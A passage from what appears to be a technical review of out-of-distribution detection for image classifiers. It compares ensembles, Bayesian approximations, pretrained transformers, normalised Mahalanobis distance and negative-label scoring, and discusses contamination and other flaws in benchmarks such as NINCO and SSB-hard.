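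*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* splits entropy in the same way, into mutual information and the average entropy of the members. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce several predictions, including ensembles and BNNs. The two parts therefore rank images similarly and can't contribute much separate information.

One reason ensembles detect OOD images better, even if diversity doesn't help, is that averaging removes noise. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that the entropy of a single network is unreliable on OOD images. An average over five networks varies less. Kim and colleagues' results on random noise images are an extreme case. Single networks had an average AUROC of 72%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between training runs, while the ensemble reached 95%. Kim and colleagues also noticed that the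 ensemble was no less confident than a single network about near-OOD images. It improved the separation by being more confident about ID images, which fits with its higher accuracy (79.5% against 74.4%).

Abe and colleagues go further and argue that a larger single network could do the same job. They use the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For this score,

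average score of the members − score of the ensemble = diversity,

so diversity measures exactly how much an image's prediction improves through averaging. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of equal overall performance. The two improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected version of its test set. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Oberdiek and colleagues included a larger network with the ensemble's accuracy, so their results don't show whether the gain of 2 to 5 points on near pairs really requires several networks.

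The main reason this might not apply to new classes is that the OOD data in these experiments are corrupted, recollected or differently sourced images of the same classes, which are shifted data in the sense of Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues. For example, if half the networks confidently call a leopard a cat and the others confidently call it a dog, the networks' average uncertainty is low, and only their high diversity reveals the problem. Running the conditional comparison on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 could show whether this happens often.

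The finding is also specific to approximations of the posterior. When Abe and colleagues used exact Bayesian inference on a simpler model, the variance was higher on OOD data even after the corresponding control. They conclude that ensemble members shouldn't count as true samples from a posterior.

Training networks to disagree doesn't reliably help either. One method in OpenOOD v1.5 gives a network several output layers and rewards them for disagreeing on outliers. On the near groups, it beats MSP by 3 points when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset but scores 3 points lower than MSP when CIFAR-100 is, even though it trains on extra data.

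### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

Ensembles and BNNs are not mutually exclusive. A deep ensemble represents the posterior by a few isolated points, while approximations such as SWAG and Laplace describe the region around one point. Combining them gives

q(w) = (1/M) Σ N(w; w_m, S_m),

a mixture of normal distributions around the M trained networks w_m. Setting every covariance S_m to zero recovers the plain ensemble. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the extra structure is worth having. They trained each of their networks 30 times, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules, and built ensembles of 2 to 20 members with and without it. Each CIFAR model faced the other CIFAR dataset and SVHN as OOD data.

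In Jordahn and colleagues' study, the Bayesian ensembles had a higher AUROC than plain ensembles at every size. With ten or more members, the margin was very small, and the Bayesian ensembles predicted the ID test data less well. The study also ranked five methods by the log probability they gave to the correct answers, with 1 as the best rank. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and ordinary training 4.6. With 20 members, SWAG averaged 3.1 and the plain ensemble had the best average, 2.2. The best approximation for OOD detection also changed with the dataset and the architecture. These conclusions are for all the data together, so the study doesn't show whether the small advantage holds on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 as well as on SVHN.

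One explanation is that each approximate posterior is too wide once it is part of an ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each member to express the right amount of uncertainty on its own, and averaging the members adds more uncertainty. When they shrank all the covariances by a common factor, predictions on ID data improved in nearly every case, although shrinking them far enough turns the Bayesian ensemble into an ordinary one.

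Memory use is also an argument against the combination. SWAG stores up to 100 extra sets of weights per network to describe its covariance, so a developer with that much memory could instead run a far larger plain ensemble. The last-layer Laplace approximation needs much less memory, and Jordahn and colleagues recommend it to those who can only run a few networks.

### Other tasks, other winners

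*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* has the widest comparison of Bayesian and distance-aware methods on ImageNet. It includes dropout, SWAG, Laplace, deep ensembles, SNGP, DDU and Mahalanobis, all on a ResNet-50. DUQ is missing from the ImageNet results because it had memory and stability problems. For methods that make several predictions per image, the researchers tried up to 14 ways of combining them into one score and kept the best.

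Its OOD images, however, are corrupted photographs of the known classes rather than images of new classes, and the corruption is at the second of five severity levels. Mahalanobis came first, but the researchers had fitted it with corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its advantage at the third level. DDU, which uses a similar idea but wasn't fitted this way, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. The fitting seems to have mattered more than the principle behind the score.

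The methods ranked differently on other tasks. When the task was to predict whether the network's answer was correct, most methods scored within 1.4 AUROC points of the ordinary network, and Mahalanobis failed. Two methods that output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass did best. They lost their lead when the task was to decide which images to leave unanswered, because that test also counts accuracy and theirs was lower. Mahalanobis scores were also uncorrelated with how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while nearly all the other methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46. The lack of correlation is an advantage for a pure OOD detector, which shouldn't flag an image of a known class just because it is ambiguous.

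Kim and colleagues combine the tasks by counting both OOD images and misclassified ID images as inputs to reject. They measure the share of such inputs among the accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the average was 73.2% for the ensemble, 74.0% for outlier exposure and 77.3% for MSP. The figures are high because OOD images make up almost 90% of the test data. The ensemble does better than outlier exposure, despite much lower AUROCs on most of the far datasets, because it makes fewer classification errors and recognises them better.

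Near-OOD images are harder to reject than misclassified ones. With MSP on the ImageNet benchmark, the same measure is 28.3% for rejecting near-OOD images and 4.2% for rejecting the network's own mistakes. The gap is partly because there were 10,000 near-OOD images and only about 1,900 mistakes. Accepting images at random would give about 55% and 19%, so MSP removes about half of the expected errors for near-OOD images and more than three-quarters for misclassified ones.

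Large studies of how well Bayesian methods stay calibrated under shift don't test whether those methods detect new classes, because calibration can only be measured on images that belong to a known class. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good detection. A model that is right 80% of the time on ID data and reports 80% confidence for every image, ID or OOD, is perfectly calibrated on the ID data, but its AUROC for OOD detection is 50%. Halving every confidence value of a calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Abe and colleagues found that even on shifted images of known classes, ensembles were no better calibrated than single networks with the same calibration on ID data.

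## Do large pretrained models close the gap on similar pairs?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned only from the ID dataset. Researchers can instead pretrain a network on a much larger collection of images and then fine-tune it, or continue training it, on the ID data. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, where the best published AUROC was about 85%. They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose to 96%, so the share of ID and OOD image pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 15% to 4%. By comparison, the ensembles in the previous section gained 2 to 5 points on near dataset pairs.

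Fort and colleagues also sorted images from the two datasets by eye and reached an AUROC of about 96%. This is only a rough estimate of human performance. They had to remember just the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is easier than remembering 100, and they don't claim that nobody could do better.

The gain depended heavily on the architecture. BiT is a family of pretrained ResNets, and MLP-Mixer is a network built from fully connected layers. The table gives AUROC in percent, first for MSP and then for Mahalanobis.

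| Network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 81.2 / 81.7 | 85.9 / 95.5 |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 83.7 / 90.1 | 85.3 / 94.6 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2 / 95.3 | 96.3 / 97.9 |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9 / 95.5 | 97.7 / 98.4 |
| ResNet-ViT hybrid | 91.7% | 92.1 / 96.2 | 97.8 / 98.5 |

The smaller BiT did worse on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 than the earlier record, despite its pretraining. The larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 as accurately as the hybrid, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was 6 points lower. Fort and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps ResNets. But every network they compare is pretrained, so the results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

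The labels used in pretraining also matter. A ViT pretrained without labels reached 88.8% with Mahalanobis distance, which beat the earlier record. A ViT pretrained with labels reached 93.1%, about 4 points higher, even though the researchers stopped its fine-tuning early so that it was no more accurate than the first.

Training on a few images from the OOD classes raised the AUROC further. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hybrid's features to recognise the 100 ID classes and the ten OOD classes, and used the total probability of the ID classes as the confidence score. The AUROC was 98.7% with one image per OOD class and 99.5% with ten. The added images came from the same classes as the OOD test images, so the result applies to known outliers that a developer wants to exclude, not to unexpected ones.

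The approach also worked on DNA. In a benchmark for identifying bacteria, the ID data are sequences of 250 base pairs from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the OOD test data come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The problem is realistic because 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample may belong to unknown classes. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of the sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. It reached a Mahalanobis AUROC of 77%, compared with 66% for the best earlier result, from a convolutional network. Using a few examples of each OOD class raised the AUROC to 88%.

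Pretraining improved detection overall, but similar bacteria remained harder to detect. The AUROC for a new class tended to rise with its genetic distance from the known classes when the pretrained transformer was used, but had no relation to genetic distance with the convolutional network and Mahalanobis distance.

### Why pretrained features help

Training a network only on CIFAR-100 doesn't encourage it to learn features beyond those needed to separate the 100 classes. For example, the network could distinguish sunflowers from turtles largely by colour, and might then classify a yellow automobile as a sunflower. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of classes is more likely to represent wheels and windows too.

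Fort and colleagues illustrate this with sunflowers and turtles as ID classes and automobiles as OOD data. In the features of a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlap. A pretrained ViT separates them even before fine-tuning, but the automobiles get clearly higher Mahalanobis scores only after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning helps because it pulls the images of each ID class closer together, and Mahalanobis distance is measured relative to the spread within a class. Pretraining keeps the new class apart from the known ones, and the smaller spread increases the Mahalanobis distance between them. Suppose an automobile image lies at a distance of 4 from the nearest class centre. If the ID images have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, the automobile is two standard deviations away and looks fairly ordinary. If fine-tuning reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 without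 moving the automobile, the automobile is eight standard deviations away.

### Has the network already seen the OOD classes?

ImageNet-21k contains labelled photographs of dogs, ships and airplanes, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Pretraining on it therefore exposes a network to the classes used as OOD in CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. The pair still tests whether the network can distinguish an airplane from the 100 ID classes, but it no longer tests how the network handles classes absent from all its training data.

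Li and colleagues raise the same objection to CLIP, whose training images from the web probably cover most everyday objects. They warn that this may inflate results and recommend testing on specialised images such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested how detection changes when the OOD classes also appear in the pretraining data. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, trained only a new last layer on the ID data, and used images of ImageNet classes as OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and MSP as the score, a ViT pretrained with labels had AUROCs of 93% and 95% on two sets of ImageNet classes. Its AUROCs were 85% and 82% on iNaturalist and the scene dataset SUN, whose images look similar to ImageNet's but show different things. This suggests that labelled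 pretraining on the OOD classes can raise AUROC by roughly 10 points, although differences in content may explain some of the gap.

Overlap can also make detection worse. On 30 ImageNet classes, a smaller ViT pretrained with labels reached 89.5%, but two ViTs pretrained on the same images without labels reached only 55.5% and 56.6%, even though they classified CIFAR-100 slightly better. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels groups the images of each class together, away from the regions that the new last layer assigns to the ID classes. Without labels, the images are more scattered, and many fall inside those regions. CLIP was also weak on the 30 classes, at 68%.

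Their remedy is to ignore the last layer and measure the distance to the nearest ID training images in the pretrained features. This raised the AUROC to almost exactly 100% for every network they tested on CIFAR. But the distance may reflect sharpness more than content, because CIFAR images are tiny and blurry when enlarged, while ImageNet photographs are sharp. With Caltech-101, which contains ordinary photographs, as the ID dataset, the remedy reached an AUROC of 96% to 99%, and for networks pretrained with labels it was hardly better than MSP.

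Other evidence suggests that overlap doesn't explain the whole benefit of pretraining:

- *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, divides the dataset's classes by whether they appear in ImageNet-21k. Most models did better on the classes that do, but networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors in both groups. The groups are very unequal, with 9 and 55 classes, and may differ in difficulty.
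- *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet with one pretrained without the classes that later counted as unseen. Results on photographs of office objects changed only slightly. The task was to sort unseen objects into new classes, however, which is not the same as flagging them.
- In the bacteria benchmark, the pretraining data included some unlabelled OOD sequences, but these came from classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. The gain of 11 points can't come from having seen the test classes, although the change from a convolutional network to a transformer may account for part of it.

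The benefit of a large pretraining set also depends on what the set contains. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave the strongest detectors on NINCO, while CLIP pretraining was often only slightly better than training on ImageNet-1k alone. This could mean that detailed labels produce better features, or that ImageNet-21k contains more of the test classes. The NINCO result is weak evidence for the first explanation.

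### Accuracy and OOD detection

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether the most accurate classifier is also the best OOD detector, as one might expect if better features improve both tasks. The study used 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1k but with different training recipes, and scored each with 21 post-hoc detectors on four groups of OOD data: the near and far groups from OpenOOD v1.5, an "extreme" group of MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a group of synthetic images.

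Detection first improved with accuracy and then got slightly worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (76.2%) and −0.08 above it. The pattern was the same in all four groups, but near-OOD scores varied less between networks and detectors than the extreme and synthetic ones.

Neither trend is strong. Many of the low-accuracy networks were trained to resist adversarial attacks, so the rise may partly reflect that training. The decline is too small to justify choosing a less accurate network, but it shows that higher accuracy alone is no reason to expect better detection. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training recipes that mix images or otherwise regularise heavily. These recipes compress the features, so ID and OOD images overlap more.

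The combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either did on its own, while the OOD group explained 34%. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near group, the combination's share rose to 33%. The choice of detector therefore seems to matter less on similar data, where all the detectors perform poorly.

ASH and ReAct performed best or nearly best on the original recipe. Researchers usually develop detectors on that recipe, so these methods may be tuned to its typical activations. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with those of the training data, lost less than 2 points on average when the recipe changed. It also distinguished OOD images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified ID images, whereas MSP's AUROC fell from 91% for correctly classified ID images to 68% for misclassified ones.

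Rozumnyi and colleagues found a clearer link between accuracy and detection on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Across 30 supervised classifiers, more accurate ones tended to miss fewer OOD images, with a rank correlation of −0.61. But the classifiers differ in architecture, size and pretraining, any of which could improve both accuracy and detection.

### Normalising the features

Fort and colleagues got their best results with Mahalanobis distance, but it works poorly with some other pretrained networks. On NINCO, it missed 58% of the OOD images with a SwinV2 transformer but only 31% with an older, less accurate ViT. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace the problem to the length of the feature vectors.

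The method models each class as a normal distribution with a shared covariance Σ. With many features, such a distribution has vectors of nearly constant length within each class, because the squared length concentrates around

tr(Σ) + ‖μ_c‖²,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances and μ_c is the class mean. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. Images with short vectors got low Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images.

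The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances:

v̂ = v / ‖v‖.

Suppose two classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 4), with a variance of 1 in each direction. A valid image of the first class has the unusually long vector (13, 0), and an OOD image has the short vector (2, 2). The squared distance to the nearest mean is 9 for the valid image and 8 for the OOD image, so the OOD image looks more familiar. Normalisation keeps only the direction of each vector, so the means become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The valid image then lies exactly on the first mean, while the OOD image, at (0.71, 0.71), is far from both.

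Müller and Hein tested 44 networks with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. The table gives the share of OOD images missed at the 95% threshold for the SwinV2 network, and for all 44 networks averaged over the five datasets.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Textures (far) | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 23.2% | 9.7% |
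| iNaturalist (far) | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| All five, average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped all but three of the networks. Two of the exceptions were ViTs whose feature lengths already fit the method's assumptions, so there was little to correct. A large ConvNeXt V2 network had the lowest rate on NINCO, at 18.4%.

Normalising the feature vectors also fixed a failure on very dissimilar data. NINCO's "unit tests" include images of a single colour, which cause little activity in the network and so produce short feature vectors. With the SwinV2 network, plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 tests, missing at least 10% of the images in each of those 10. The normalised version passed all 17.

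### Supervised models on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Even with these improvements, detectors miss most of the OOD images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The lowest miss rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for a supervised classifier was 64.4%. They got it with DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, using the normalised version of relative Mahalanobis distance as the score.

DINOv3-7B learned its features without labels, and Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a last layer on ImageNet-1k. MSP missed 80.2% of out-of-distribution images with this network, as Miyai and colleagues' results would suggest. Plain Mahalanobis distance missed 93.0%, and normalisation reduced this to 74.8%. The choice of score can therefore matter a great deal for one network, even though the best scores for the strongest networks give similar results.

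Pretraining had a modest effect. Among the 30 classifiers, the best detector for each missed an average of 79.0% of out-of-distribution images when the classifier was trained only on ImageNet-1k, and 73.7% when it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. In all seven comparisons of the same architecture with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, the pretrained version did better, by 4.7 points on average. For two ViTs with CLIP pretraining, an extra stage of training on 12,000 labelled ImageNet classes reduced the share missed by 3.4 points and raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Labels from a wider set of classes evidently improve detection as well as classification, but the gain is small compared with the number of images still missed.

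### Negative labels

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without any training on the ID dataset, by picking the class name whose vector is most similar to the image's. The usual OOD scores have the same problem as a softmax, since they compare the image only with ID class names. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best such score for each of eight models missed 71.8% to 87.0% of the OOD images.

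Negative-label scoring adds names of things outside the ID classes. Let h(x) be the image vector and t a name vector, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is

a(x, t) = exp(h(x)·t / 0.01).

With ID names t_c and negative labels n_m, the confidence score is

s(x) = Σ a(x, t_c) / (Σ a(x, t_c) + Σ a(x, n_m)),

and a low score suggests an OOD input. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to ID names.

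Suppose that, for the Denison barb mislabelled "electric ray", h(x)·t is 0.25 for that label and negligible for every other ID name. If the only negative label is "bicycle pump", with a value of 0.20, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.99, and the detector accepts the fish. If the only negative label is "Denison barb", with a value of 0.28, the score is 1/(1 + e³) = 0.05, and the detector rejects it. Dividing by 0.01 lets a small advantage for the right name decide the result, but only if that name is in the list of negative labels.

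Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists. One contained 5,000 words from WordNet, a lexical database, chosen to be as unlike the ID names as possible. For another, they asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 classes easily confused with each ID class, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd". They also tried both lists together and, as a limiting case, the true names of the OOD images. The table gives the share of OOD images missed, averaged over the eight models.

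| OOD dataset | WordNet | GPT-5.4 neighbours | Both | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | – |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

The best word list depends on the dataset pair. Distant words work best for plants and scenes, close neighbours work best for Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the combination works best for NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Using more neighbours didn't help on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the models missed 60.9% of the images with about 74 neighbours per class, slightly more than with 20.

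SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest models, missed 71.8% without negative labels, 51.3% with the GPT-5.4 neighbours and 6.0% with the true names. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that its features are good enough to solve the benchmark and that the missing names limit its performance. The near-perfect separation with the true names does show that the image vectors contain the necessary information. Fort and colleagues had found the same with CLIP, whose AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 rose from 69% to 95% when they added the ten CIFAR-10 names.

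But adding the 522 true names changes the task. The model then only has to choose among about 1,500 known categories, which include those of all the OOD images. This is much easier than noticing that an image fits none of the ID classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a class that is supposed to be OOD was in fact part of the ID training data. A classifier given the labels can separate that class almost perfectly, while a detector fitted only to ID data may do no better than chance.

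The 51.3% may also be slightly optimistic, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the neighbour lists and supplied descriptions that helped the annotators name the OOD images. The lists may therefore match this dataset's labels better than they would match another dataset's. A list of neighbours can also only cover things that a person or language model can already name. It could help a wildlife classifier reject a known species that its developers left out, but it offers much less protection against a species or disease that nobody has described yet.

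## When is a hard benchmark itself misleading?

A low score on a pair of similar datasets may reflect a fault in the test data instead of a weakness in the detector. Some images labeled OOD show ID classes. Others differ from the ID data only in ways that the training labels gave the classifier no reason to learn. Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag some of the images.

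### ID objects in OOD datasets

Contamination is the presence of ID classes in an OOD test set. *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, checks for it by visually inspecting 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. It counts an image as ID if it shows an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and leaves out unclear cases. The middle column gives the results for eight datasets.

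| OOD dataset | Images with ID objects | FPR@95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Samples of 400 give a margin of error of up to 5 points, which is small compared with most of these rates.

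Sometimes an OOD class overlaps with an ID class. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases the classes are distinct, but some OOD images contain ID objects. The "striped" class in Textures includes zebras, and photographs of table knives often show a plate, which is also an ImageNet class. Filtering by class name can't catch these images, and it also misses some overlapping classes. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other breed in the hierarchy behind ImageNet, but its images mostly show German shepherds.

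The effect on FPR@95 (here the share of OOD images missed) is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of contaminated images, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its miss rate on the images that really are OOD. Then

measured FPR@95 = c·a + (1 − c)·f.

The right-hand column of the table assumes that f is zero and that the detector accepts 95% of the contaminated images, as it does with ordinary ID images. A detector that misses 20% of the real OOD images in SSB-hard would then appear to miss 51%.

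Real detectors accept fewer contaminated images than this. Rozumnyi and colleagues' best result on SSB-hard with EVA02-L was 33.1%, below the 39.5% for a "perfect" detector. If the contamination estimate is right, EVA02-L must have rejected at least a fifth of the contaminated images, and the benchmark counts these rejections as successes. The ID object in those images may have been small or partly hidden, or the network may have learned finer distinctions in pretraining, such as between the rainbow lorikeet and the other birds in ImageNet's "lorikeet" class.

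Contamination tends to penalise the better classifier. One example in the NINCO paper is a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, so the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with detecting an OOD image.

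Removing the contaminated images lowers the measured rate by c(a − f), so the drop is largest when a detector separates contaminated images well from real OOD images. With a Vision Transformer on Species, the rate fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. Dividing these drops by c shows that Mahalanobis accepted contaminated images about 58 points more often than real OOD images, compared with 45 points for MSP. On Places, the rate fell by 19.6 points for MSP and 26.3 for Mahalanobis. Contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden part of the difference between them.

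### How NINCO was cleaned, and its unit tests

NINCO's creators chose 64 classes, mostly species of plants and animals, and inspected every image themselves. They excluded anything that could fall under any name for an ImageNet class. For instance, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class lists "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal would have been acceptable because it isn't a sea lion. They also removed images in which an ID object was even partly visible, ambiguous images, and images that didn't show the OOD class, such as photographs of animal tracks.

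The inspectors were shown a Vision Transformer's top five predictions for each image as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This probably made them more likely to notice objects that the network also recognised. The out-of-distribution classes weren't chosen at random either, since nobody can sample at random from everything a camera might capture. NINCO therefore avoids most contamination, but a detector's average score on it doesn't estimate how often the detector would fail in deployment.

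Results for individual classes are more informative. The best combination in the paper, a pretrained Vision Transformer with Mahalanobis distance, missed 27.5% of the images in an average class. It missed none of the California pitcher plants but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions. It also missed 84% of the doughnuts, many of which it mistook for bagels. A Vision Transformer trained on the larger set of ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the fur seals "fur seal", so it is possible to recognise them.

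A detector that does well on hard images can still fail on trivial ones. NINCO's 17 unit tests include noise, coloured stripes and plain black, white or grey images, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM did better than MSP on the average NINCO class, missing 42% of the images compared with 47%. But ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image in the unit tests, while MSP rejected them all. A broken or covered camera could easily produce images like these.

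### Differences that the labels don't require

Some OOD images contain no ID object and yet may be impossible for a given classifier to detect. Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, argue that a classifier learns only the differences it needs to tell its training classes apart. In the simplest version of their theory, each of k classes is a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and the same spread in every direction. The semantic difference space is

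S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ},

which contains every direction in which the class means differ and has at most k − 1 dimensions. The directions at right angles to S form the covariate space. Under mild assumptions about training, a linear classifier's weights along those directions shrink to zero.

Suppose two ID classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0). S is then the horizontal axis. An OOD group centred at (3, 50) produces the same outputs as the first class, so no score computed from the outputs can separate the two, however far apart they are. A group centred at (0, 0) is easier to detect because it lies between the classes, where the classifier is unsure.

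The theorem covers only the classifier's outputs. A score that measured distance in the original plane would detect the group at (3, 50), but Long and colleagues left such scores out of their experiment on synthetic data. In a deep network, distance scores would also fail if the network's features had discarded the same directions, and their experiment with dogs suggests that this can happen.

They trained one ResNet-50 on 100 dog breeds as separate classes. They trained another with the same breeds merged into one class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested how well each network separated the 100 known breeds from 26 new ones. The table gives AUROC in percent, and its last two columns use non-dog classes as the OOD data.

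| Detector | New breeds, merged / separate | Non-dog classes, merged / separate |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4 / 74.0 | 81.1 / 95.2 |
| KNN | 50.3 / 75.4 | 74.7 / 98.0 |
| RMDS | 50.7 / 76.3 | 80.3 / 93.5 |
| GradNorm | 50.1 / 58.9 | 61.5 / 94.3 |

With merged labels, none of the 15 detectors in the study, including those based on distances between features, got above 53% on new breeds. The images of new breeds were the same in both cases, so the labels and the other training images account for the difference. The network trained only on dogs was also very good at flagging things that aren't dogs, which is another reason far pairs are easy.

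An AUROC of 50% for the merged network is arguably the right result. A new breed is still a dog, so a network trained on the class "dog" should treat it as in-distribution. Long and colleagues conclude that an unseen breed is a fair OOD class for ImageNet-1k, which has over 100 breeds, but not for CIFAR-10.

Their other experiment, which used pictures of several hundred kinds of object in six styles, fits the theory less well. As the theory predicts, networks trained to classify style were close to chance at flagging new objects, with an AUROC of 51.4% for MSP, compared with 75.1% for networks trained to classify objects. But the networks trained to classify objects also flagged quick sketches, a style absent from their training data, with an AUROC of 80.4%. Their AUROC for clip art was 53.0%.

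Long and colleagues explain that the sketches also differ from the training images within the semantic difference space. As evidence, they note that the network named only 14.5% of the sketched objects correctly, compared with 61.7% for clip art. This is plausible, but it means that researchers can't predict from the labels alone which differences a network will detect. If they can tell only after testing whether a shift lies inside the space, the theory is also hard to refute.

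### A probe for separability

To check existing benchmarks, Long and colleagues freeze a trained network and fit a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. They train it on half of the OOD dataset and an equal number of ID images, and measure separability by its AUROC. A value near 100% suggests the dataset may be too easy, and a low value suggests the network can't represent the difference. The table compares the probe on a ResNet-50 with the best of ten post-hoc detectors.

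| Dataset tested against ImageNet-1k | Probe AUROC | Best detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| SSB-hard | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-R (restyled images) | 96.4% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected images) | 66.5% | 58.9% |

Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures nearly solved and would keep them mainly as sanity checks. They recommend SSB-hard for further research because the probe outperforms the detectors on it by so much. Only ImageNet-V2 has low separability, and none of the five conventional OOD datasets proved inseparable. A detector shouldn't separate ImageNet-V2, because it contains ordinary photographs of ID classes. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R also show ID classes but are easy to separate, which Long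 and colleagues take as a sign that training on ImageNet teaches a network more than the differences between classes.

The probe's AUROC of 96.8% on SSB-hard is difficult to take at face value. If the 41.6% of SSB-hard images with ID objects looked like ordinary ID images, even a detector that separated all the others perfectly would reach only 79.2%, because it would rank those images at random. But the probe learned from about 24,500 SSB-hard images, so it may have come to recognise the particular OOD classes, or the look of the dataset, as the detectors that Lee and Kang fitted on OOD data did. Its high AUROC shows that the features contain a usable difference, but not that a detector could find it without OOD examples.

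### What should a detector accept?

In the full-spectrum tests of OpenOOD v1.5, a detector should accept altered images of the ID classes. One reason Zhang and colleagues give is that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something new. For ImageNet-1k, they add 10,000 corrupted images (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths), 30,000 restyled ones and 10,000 newly collected ones to the 45,000 ordinary ID images.

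MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls from 76.0% in the standard test to 60.8% in this one. The lower figure is an average over ordinary and shifted ID images, and 53% of the ID images are shifted. MSP's AUROC for near-OOD images against shifted ID images alone must therefore be about 47%, which means it is slightly more likely to flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar style than an object from a new class. Even for the far group, the same calculation gives only about 61%.

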